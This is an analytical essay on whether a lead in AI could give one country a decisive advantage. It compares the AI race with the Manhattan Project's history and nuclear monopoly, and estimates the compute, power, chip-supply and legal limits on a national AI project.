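The lead over open-weight models, measured in time, has not clearly grown or shrunk. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as far behind at its release in November 2026 as Meta's Llama had been in July 2024, though lags were longer in between. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose only from three months to four. In hacking, AISI found that the lag narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven by July 2026. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October, but it used different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened again.

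*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, based on scaling, reasoning and agents. The time open-weight models take to match the closed model that started an era has halved with each new era. This is good evidence that followers copy breakthroughs faster than they used to. But the leaders also move on faster, so followers can match an era's first model sooner and still be just as far behind the newest one.

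A four-month lag is now a larger gap in capability than it used to be, because progress has sped up. The ECI frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so four months amount to almost 5 points. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning, the same lag would be 2 points.

### What a lead of months is worth

According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. At that rate, a three-month lead lets the leader's AI handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's can, and a nine-month lead raises that ratio to almost five. Such an advantage is valuable in business or hacking, but far smaller than the ratios in the thousands that the fastest takeoff scenarios assume.

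The number of chips matters as well. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country can do far more research. The United States has more chips than China, so the lag between their models understates its advantage.

Kokotajlo thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a rapid takeoff. Raschka's 93 days, or about 0.25 years, is just below that range, while a nine-month lead would be well inside it. But Kokotajlo meant a lead that lasted through the takeoff. Today's lags show only that followers can keep up while they have access to the leaders' models and at least some of their chips.

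tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's own capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and similar means. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. The same distinction matters if those companies speed up. If they stopped selling access to their best models just as AI began to improve very quickly, China would lose part of what has kept it close, and a lead of a few months could grow.

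For now, a six-month lead is probably too short to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, because the rival would have equally capable AI long before the attacker had built the equipment it needed.

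## What the Manhattan Project achieved, and how long its monopoly lasted

The United States tested an atomic bomb, the most destructive weapon anyone had built, in July 1945. No other country had one until the Soviet test of August 1949, just over four years later. What the United States could and couldn't do with the bomb after building it is better evidence about whether a technological lead produces a singleton than how it built the bomb. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI are usually thinking of how it was built.

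### Building the bomb

Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and Albert Einstein put their warning in a letter that reached President Roosevelt in October 1939. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the Department of Energy, dates the government's first spending, $6,000, to February 1940. The work stayed small until a British report in July 1941 estimated that it would take scientists about two years to make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry.

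German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, but they were hardly nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies learned this only from an intelligence mission in 1944, when the Americans had already built most of their factories. It would have been reckless in 1942 to assume that Germany was far from a bomb, but the example shows that a government can race for years without knowing whether it has a rival.

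The hardest part was making the fuel. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. It is chemically identical to the rest and almost the same weight. In 1940 a single machine would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. The alternative was plutonium, an artificial element that a nuclear reactor can make from ordinary uranium, but nobody had yet built a reactor.

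In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders could not tell which of four methods would work best, so they recommended pursuing all of them. They dropped one, the centrifuge, that November. The project built full-scale factories for the other three without first building the usual pilot plants. One used magnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones, one forced uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch, and the third made plutonium.

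This saved time but caused a lot of trouble. The first magnetic separators leaked and short-circuited, and General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, had to shut them down. Builders started on the gas plant before anyone could make a good enough barrier for it. The parallel routes had begun as insurance against failure, but Groves eventually ran the uranium methods in sequence, with one plant's slightly enriched uranium feeding the next. He also added another method that the navy had developed separately.

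Groves secured a higher priority for materials within days of taking over in September 1942. When there was not enough copper for the magnets, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury.

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*, found in a once-secret personnel report that the project had 125,310 workers at its peak. He estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb at some point during the war. At one site, about a fifth of the construction workers left every month. The project was mainly construction and manufacturing, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand workers at most.

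The project cost $2.2 billion in total, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million. In its most expensive year it took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP and 1 per cent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The American programme to build the B-29, the bomber that dropped the bombs on Japan, cost more, at about $3 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

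### How secrecy worked and failed

Many workers did not know what they had been making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it. Gosling thinks the main advantage of secrecy was that Groves could make decisions without worrying about ordinary politics.

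An article from the Federation of American Scientists points out that public calls for a new Manhattan Project contradict themselves, because people lobbied for the first one only in private.

Secrecy worked much better against Congress than against the Soviet Union. *Building the Bombs* (Loeber, 2002) identifies three spies at Los Alamos. The most damaging, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviets a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its important dimensions on 2 June 1945, six weeks before the first test. He had already told them that plutonium would not work in the simpler type of bomb, which saved them a great deal of wasted effort. Ted Hall, another physicist, independently supplied much of the same information. This reassured Soviet officials, who worried that the Americans might be feeding them false designs.

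Loeber blames hasty background checks, looser travel rules and weekly meetings at which scientists discussed every aspect of the bomb. The meetings sped up the work but gave even junior staff a fairly complete picture of it. American codebreakers did not find the evidence that led to Fuchs until September 1949, after the Soviet test.

Loeber thinks Fuchs saved the Soviet Union several years. The historian David Holloway's estimate is lower, since he thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Even with the stolen design, they needed more than four years to build one. The American monopoly lasted as long as it did because factories were much harder to copy than secrets. The Soviets had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, with a workforce that some estimates put at 600,000.

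### Four years with the only bombs

The United States had very few bombs for most of its monopoly. The table uses figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. A kiloton is the explosive power of 1,000 tons of TNT.

| Year | American bombs | Total power in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
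| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 |

NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, an outside estimate, gives higher figures than the official ones, including 235 bombs in 1949. Even the official figures may make the early arsenal look too strong. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for only seven bombs, and none was fully assembled.

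This shortage was partly a choice. Spending on the project fell from $939 million in 1944 to $281 million in 1946. Wellerstein describes how Groves's organization decayed while Congress argued about what should replace it. A government determined to dominate the world would have expanded the factories in 1945 instead of letting their staff leave.

Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Each weighed about five tons and took 39 people more than two days to assemble. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. All were stationed at one base in New Mexico and could not reach most Soviet cities without airfields abroad. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but these were ordinary B-29s that could not carry atomic bombs.

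In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning parts of western Europe. The Soviet Union had won the Second World War despite losing roughly ten times as many people.

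This is strong evidence that the monopoly never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could have done terrible damage without facing nuclear retaliation, but it would still have had to defeat the largest army in Europe and then occupy the Soviet Union. This might have been different if the monopoly had lasted ten years. By 1955 the United States had 2,422 bombs, including some hydrogen bombs. A single hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released about 15,000 kilotons, more than the whole arsenal of 1950. But by 1955 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too.

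### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to turn its monopoly into a permanent system of control by international agreement. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working.

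This authority would have been able to stop any country from building the most powerful weapon in the world, which is a large part of the first power in Bostrom's definition. It would not have been a full singleton, because it would have had no control over taxes or borders.

Days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before working out the controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

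Each side had good reasons to distrust the order of steps the other proposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their only advantage over a much larger army in exchange for a promise. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the negotiations.

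The monopoly gave the Americans little to bargain with. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The Americans were asking him to accept a permanent restriction in return for ending a disadvantage that he expected to end himself within a few years. A leader in AI whose rivals were only months behind might have the same problem.

### Why the United States did not attack

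Some Americans wanted to use the bomb before the Soviet Union had its own. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control.

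None of this became policy. About 12 million Americans were in uniform in 1945, but only about 1.5 million two years later. In early 1946, soldiers still overseas protested because they were not going home fast enough. It would have been very hard to persuade these men and their families to support a war against a country that had been an ally the year before.

President Truman was cautious too. He kept the bombs under civilian control, refusing in 1948 to hand them over to the armed forces. In 1950 he publicly rejected preventive war after his navy secretary called for it, and the air force suspended a general who said he was ready to bomb the Soviet Union.

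An attack on the Soviet bomb programme alone would have meant smaller losses, but the Americans did not know where its main sites were. They also thought they had more time. Groves had guessed that the Soviet Union might need 20 years, and in 1949 American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. If the president expected the monopoly to last, he had no obvious reason to start a war that year.

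It is hard to say how much political restraint mattered, because American leaders never had to choose between holding back and an easy victory. The case shows that a democracy with a weapon no one else has can decline to use it against its main rival for four years, but not what the same government would have done with enough bombs to win quickly.

### How AI differs from the bomb

The Manhattan Project had one goal, and everyone could see when the project had reached it. AI development has no such endpoint, because the leading companies keep building better models. The contrast is less sharp after 1945, because the United States went on to develop hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and more accurate warheads. Norris (2013) writes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched all these advances. But once both countries could destroy each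 other, further improvements mattered much less. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point beyond which a lead stops being useful.

Ownership is the difference critics emphasize most. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium factories, worked for its costs plus one dollar, gave its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. AI companies have investors to repay and customers worldwide. An article in the South China Morning Post argues that the American government owned the Manhattan Project but would not own AI, because it depends on private firms.

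These customers make an AI monopoly harder to keep, because they can distil the model they pay to use, whereas nobody could buy time on a plutonium reactor and use it to build a copy. On the other hand, AI can pay for its own expansion, so a profitable AI company would not depend on Congress for funding. The bomb makers did, and they lost 70 per cent of their funding within two years of peak spending.

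Atomic bombs and advanced AI both depend on something scarce. During the war the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, and Groves's estimate that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years relied partly on his belief that the Soviet Union had little ore of its own. It found some in Germany, Czechoslovakia and central Asia. This is a reason to doubt that export controls on chips will hold China back for long, though advanced chips are harder to replace than ore because only a few factories can make them.

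Theft could also matter more in AI than it did for the bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, but they still had to build an industry to use it. Stolen weights are a finished product, so a thief with enough chips to run them would not have to wait four years, as the Soviets did.

AI also has many uses besides weapons. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares it with electricity, which was vital to modern armies but never had a Manhattan Project. The comparison is evidence against the idea that states end up controlling every militarily important technology. It is weaker if AI advances suddenly, since electricity spread over decades and no country expected to defeat the others by electrifying first.

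For the singleton question, the most important difference between AI and nuclear bombs is that AI could help build better AI. American factories made 123 bombs in 1949 because people had improved the factories, and owning bombs did nothing to speed up the next year's production. If AI capability doubled every year, a four-year lead would make the leader 16 times as capable as its rival. If it doubled every four months, the same lead would make the leader about 4,000 times as capable. The nuclear monopoly's failure to produce a singleton is therefore only weak evidence about an AI lead of the same length, though no AI developer has a lead close to four years.

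### Critics of the comparison

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) says the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least 50 others, including electricity and contact with aliens. She thinks it usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the heads of a few AI companies decide when to release models that might eventually help people harm millions.

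But she points out that a president launches nuclear weapons, whereas an AI company makes a capability available and other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful tool to the public. A company that keeps its best model to itself reduces the opportunities for misuse, but it also keeps the power that a release would have shared.

In a Financial Times column, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) describes the Manhattan Project as the ideal example of industrial policy run by government experts. AI, by contrast, came out of search engines and advertising, and companies funded it first from their own huge cash reserves and then increasingly through Wall Street. Its leading figures are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about existential risk, people immediately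 suspect them of seeking regulation that would protect their companies.

Tooze is right that this makes AI harder to govern, but a state could still take over a technology that began in private hands. Gosling notes that private foundations paid for most American uranium research in 1939 and 1940, and the army was in charge two years later. However, taking over some of the world's most valuable companies would be much harder than taking over a few university laboratories.

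He also observes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilization, and that the danger to all humanity came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. This fits the stockpile figures. So for people who worry about human extinction, the Cold War arms race is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project.

### Apollo as a model

Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare) that the United States should copy the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project. Apollo was civilian and public, and its guidance and propulsion technology had both civilian and military uses. They think a secret military project would concentrate power, make the public distrust AI and push China into a militarized race, which the United States might lose because China builds infrastructure so quickly.

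Their programme would help small businesses adopt AI, fund research that companies neglect, invest in safety and electricity, and conduct diplomacy with China. They reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" that gave its owner a decisive advantage just by existing. They think the country that uses AI most widely will do best.

Apollo is a good model for spreading AI through an economy but an odd one for avoiding a race. The United States paid for it because the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into space. Like the Manhattan Project, it had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Apollo cost $98 billion over 14 years, compared with $22 billion over five for the Manhattan Project, both in 2008 dollars. Chessen and Martell say that each took about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, but the Congressional Research Service gives that figure only for the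 peak year.

The choice between the two models depends on what AI turns out to be. If its benefits come mainly from wide use, secrecy would waste most of them. An open programme would also give rivals a better chance of building superintelligence. If the first superintelligence could disarm every other country, that might be dangerous, but it would also make a singleton less likely.

### What the comparison is good for

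Some supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI use the name only to mean mobilization. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the aim as bringing together public and private talent and AI infrastructure. That aim is reasonable, but many large programmes share it, and it doesn't specify what the project would achieve.

A better defence admits that the technologies are very different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 academic works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, ranging from early development to international agreements and domestic safety rules. It argues that such lessons can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. Nuclear physics doesn't explain how AI models behave, but with either technology governments have to judge their rivals' progress, protect secrets and decide whether to trust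 one another.

Historians can now compare what each side believed in the early nuclear age with what was true. In 1944 two of the project's senior scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, predicted that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. They were almost exactly right, while Groves, who knew the factories best, was wrong by about 16 years. Confident forecasts of how long China would need to catch up in AI deserve caution, even when they come from people inside the leading companies.

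Like the Baruch Plan, any agreement to limit AI has to settle who gives up an advantage first. Kokotajlo and his colleagues deal with this in Plan A by having the United States and China make their data centres vulnerable to each other at the same time. Baruch had no equivalent to offer, because only the United States had bombs to give up.

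## What unlimited military money could buy

In 1942 the Manhattan Project could afford the copper it needed but could not find enough of it. A government that put no limit on its AI budget would soon be limited instead by the supply of advanced chips, memory, electricity and skilled people. It would also have to wait for experiments that must run one after another.

### An estimate of a national project

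Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how much computing power such a project could gather. They assumed that the US government would start it, pool private companies' chips, and spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's 0.4 per cent would be about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's 0.8 per cent about $244 billion.

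Their first method was to price the chips directly:

operations in a training run = spending on chips × operations per second per dollar × seconds × share of capacity used

The estimate assumes three years of spending at Apollo's level, with 80 per cent going on hardware whose performance for the money improves by 30 per cent each year. Running at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations.

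The second method projected Nvidia's American sales forward. By the end of 2027 the United States would have chips equal to 27 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power), which implied a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹. That is about 500 times the largest training run by mid-2025, and 10,000 times the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4.

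Berg and Ho expected American companies to buy the 27 million chips in the second method anyway, so the government would gain mainly by putting them under unified control.

Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, somewhat more than New York City uses on average, and that gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. Their power estimate looks too low. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 27 million H100 equivalents would need 29 gigawatts, or about 15 if chips became twice as efficient. The assumptions behind Berg and Ho's estimate include 40 per cent utilization. If they reduced the power in proportion, they reduced it too much, because a chip that is waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity.

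### Is one giant training run the right measure?

The leading companies have since made a lot of progress without training runs anywhere near this size. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a two-thousandth of Berg and Ho's figure. Some of those models advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ FLOPs to train") reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. A reply on *backslashN's Shortform* points out that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

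Anthropic had enough chips for much bigger runs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that it was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40 per cent utilization, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. The company evidently chose to use most of its chips for other work. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments rather than final training runs, and that by 2025 about half of OpenAI's total computing served customers.

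A national project with 27 million chips would therefore probably run far more experiments, and far more copies of any AI researchers it had, rather than use all the chips on one enormous model. That could still be a great advantage, but the comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates it.

### Private companies already spend more

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table compares the top of that range with government programmes, using the GDP of about $30.5 trillion that Berg and Ho's figures imply. The defence figure comes from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

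| Spending | Billions of dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak, scaled to today's economy | 122 | 0.4% |
| Apollo's peak, scaled to today's economy | 244 | 0.8% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 plans | 740 | 2.4% |
| US defence, current fiscal year | about 1,000 | 3.3% |

As a share of the economy, the four companies are investing about six times as much as the Manhattan Project did and three times as much as Apollo. Some of this investment is abroad, and some has little to do with AI, since about a third of Amazon's investment in the third quarter was outside its cloud business. But the total leaves out SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and plans to invest up to $88 billion.

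Federal spending on AI is tiny by comparison. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies committed $7.2 billion under these contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. The four companies invested that much about every three days in the third quarter of 2026. The contracts could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion, nearly 99 per cent of it for the Defense Department, but most of that is a ceiling on future orders. The Genesis Mission adds only a few billion dollars.

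The state has also fallen behind companies as an owner of AI supercomputers. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The computing power of the leading corporate systems was growing 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones, so the ratio between them was doubling about every two years.

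Berg and Ho thought a national project could bring forward the growth of computing power by about two years. Private investment has since removed much of that opportunity. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. If it did so twice more, it alone would have about 28 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, as much as Berg and Ho estimated for the whole national project. OpenAI's own forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, reported in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), implies slightly slower growth.

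The Pentagon could easily afford to buy as much computing power as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's annual rate at close to $40 billion. Together, these sums equal 9 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

### What runs out after money

A government would have to compete for chips that already have buyers. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce it grew three- to fourfold. If factories can deliver only 10 million chips this year at any price, a government that doubles the total money offered for them doubles the price without increasing the supply.

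Supply is a little more flexible than that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. A government could also promise to buy everything a new factory makes for ten years, which might persuade chipmakers to build more than they would for private customers. But a chip factory takes years to build, so this money would buy many more chips in 2030 than in 2027.

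Chips also need fast memory, which only a few companies make, and good connections to one another, especially for running AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A government that ordered processors without securing enough memory could run fewer agents than it had expected from their raw computing power.

Even the richest buyers sometimes cannot spend as much as they planned. Microsoft cut its expected investment for 2026 by $5 billion because capacity it had ordered from other companies was late.

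Electricity is the next problem. *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centres in the regional electricity market serving 13 states and Washington, DC, equal to about 30 per cent of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. Some of these plans are probably duplicates, because developers ask several utilities about the same project before choosing a site.

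The same region has 55 per cent of America's titanium capacity, half of its aluminium capacity and 31 per cent of its steel capacity. In a major war, arms factories and the military's data centres would need more power at the same time. This would be a bigger problem for a military buyer than for a commercial one, because the military would need both the arms and the data centres.

Voters can also object. Trump declared the electricity grid essential to national defence in April 2026, and less than three months later New York's governor stopped new very large data centres for a year so that residents would not have to pay for power lines that the centres might never use. With more money, the government could pay for the lines itself, but it could not make people want to live next to them. Data centres are also an obvious place to save power when it runs short. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency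 order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a federal emergency order in October let a power distributor tell its largest customers to switch to back-up supplies.

Skilled people are also hard to hire quickly. In 2025 Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages. It also owned more AI computing power than OpenAI rented, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as spending heavily to catch up. Musk's xAI built some of the world's largest data centres, then rented one of them to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Both companies had money and chips, as a new government project would, but they were still behind competitors with better models.

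Extra engineers, human or AI, would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent, though METR's later estimate for Anthropic was much higher.

Finally, some work has to happen in order. Developers usually test a method at a small scale before they risk a large run on it, and Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. Suppose a project wants to go from 10²⁶ operations to 2 × 10²⁹, never increases the size of a run more than tenfold at once, and needs 100 days for each run. It will need four runs, which take 400 days even if the chips are free. A rich project would still have to complete these stages in order, but it could reduce the risk of having to start again by testing many methods side by side at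 each stage, as Groves did with his uranium plants.

### China's chip funds

China has already tried spending heavily on chips without full access to the best technology. Its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, has invested in the industry since 2014, and its third round raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Export controls prevented Chinese chipmakers from using that money to buy the most advanced manufacturing machines.

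One result is the data centre that Huawei has built in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. China as a whole had a fifth of America's AI computing power in 2025.

Chinese companies can now train good models on Chinese chips, which would have been much harder without state support. But after more than ten years, the funds have not produced replacements for the foreign machines and know-how that China cannot buy.

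The United States has access to those machines, so it would get more for its money than China would. But it depends on factories in Taiwan for most of its advanced chips, and Berg and Ho warn that a national project might begin during a war over Taiwan. The United States would then have some of China's problem, an unlimited budget with too little to spend it on.

### Going to the front of the queue

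A state can order suppliers to serve it first, which a rich company cannot do. In the United States, Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts for goods and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

An agency puts one of two ratings on its order and can specify a delivery date, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A company must fill a "DO" order before ordinary orders, and a "DX" order before DO and ordinary orders. The USCC wants the DX rating for AI.

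Suppose a supplier can deliver 100,000 chips a month, and its customers want 150,000. If the government places a rated order for 60,000, the supplier must deliver those first and share the remaining 40,000 among everyone else. The government gets all its chips without bidding up the price, but the supplier still makes only 100,000. A rating on its own moves the shortage from the government to other customers, which for AI would include the companies the project needs.

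Ratings also work best within the United States. The president could make Nvidia serve the government first from the chips it has, but American law does not control which customers a factory in Taiwan serves first.

The act's third title lets the government support new production to increase supply. Trump's April declarations on electricity came under this title. Boudreau (2026) reports in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that by October the Energy Department was using the act's funds to get more out of the grid, because an earlier grant programme was running out of money. This funding is useful but far from unlimited.

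The act's power to requisition property lapsed in June 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), so Berg and Ho are mistaken when they say in a note that the act would let a project requisition power plants. A government that wanted to seize data centres or power stations today would need another law. Even without one, it might take up much of a company's capacity by placing a large rated order for cloud computing, since the act's first title covers services as well as goods. The company would remain in private hands.

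Even the remaining powers last only if Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and most were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill to extend them for five years would also add conditions on when the president could use priority orders. In December the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) set out procedures for rated orders in energy, which suggests the administration still considers the powers in force and expects to use them more.

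### Pooling may matter more than money

If chip supply is limited in the short run, a project can grow quickly only by taking chips from others. Berg and Ho estimate that merging American computing resources would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have, even without extra power stations.

One way to judge what this is worth is to ask how long researchers would need to get the same benefit from better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so that a given result needs a sixth of the computing power it needed a year earlier. Then

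months gained = 12 × ln(increase in computing power) ÷ ln(6)

A 4.5-fold increase is worth about ten months. According to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.6 million, for a total of 6.1 million.

| What the project pools | Compared with | Increase | Months gained |
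|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading American labs | OpenAI alone | 3.5-fold | 8 |
| Five leading American labs | Anthropic alone | 5.1-fold | 11 |
| All AI chips in the United States | OpenAI alone | about 7-fold | 13 |

The last row assumes that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide, as Epoch AI estimates, and that three-quarters were in the United States, a share based on the Carnegie Endowment's figure for May 2025. Many of those chips are used to select advertisements or recommend videos, so a government could take them without interrupting AI research.

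If the government doubled the four companies' investment, the total would be almost 5 per cent of GDP. Two more doublings would bring it to about 19 per cent, the level of a war economy. Even if chip prices stayed the same, so that eight times the money bought eight times the chips, the gain would be about 14 months, compared with 13 months from pooling all the chips already in the country.

These figures are rough. They treat computing power and better algorithms as interchangeable, which may not hold for large changes. A 4.5-fold increase in computing power would equal only eight months of algorithmic progress if algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, and 16 months if they became three times as efficient. AI may already be making algorithms improve faster, in which case pooling gains fewer months but each month of lead matters more. The formula also leaves out the methods that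 companies hide from one another, which a merged project could combine.

The best Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind, so another ten months could extend the American lead to 13 to 17 months. That would be within the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive. But the merged project would need time to turn its extra chips into better models, and it would have to gain more from the merger than it lost.

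### What a takeover would cost

The most obvious loss is revenue. OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May. If the government stopped OpenAI from serving customers and gave all its chips to research, the research would have about twice as much computing power. By the formula above, that would gain less than five months, and around a billion users would lose access.

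A government with unlimited money could replace $85 billion of revenue fairly easily, but replacing the investors would be harder. Alphabet alone has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment and capacity in future years, and suppliers expand because of promises like that. If shareholders thought the state might take over what they had paid for, they might stop investing, and the government would have to provide most of the $740 billion a year itself just to keep the industry growing as before.

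State money would be more useful if private money ran out. Three of the four companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on investment than their businesses brought in. At the end of October, fears about this spending helped cut the value of the largest technology companies by more than $1 trillion in a day. If investors stopped funding AI, a government that kept buying chips could pull ahead of countries whose companies had stopped.

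Some staff would leave. Researchers who care mostly about pay might stay if the government matched it, but others object to military work on principle. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Denford and colleagues describe how the defence secretary responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which effectively ended its work for the federal government. After a takeover, every employee would face the same choice, and those most in demand could most easily go elsewhere.

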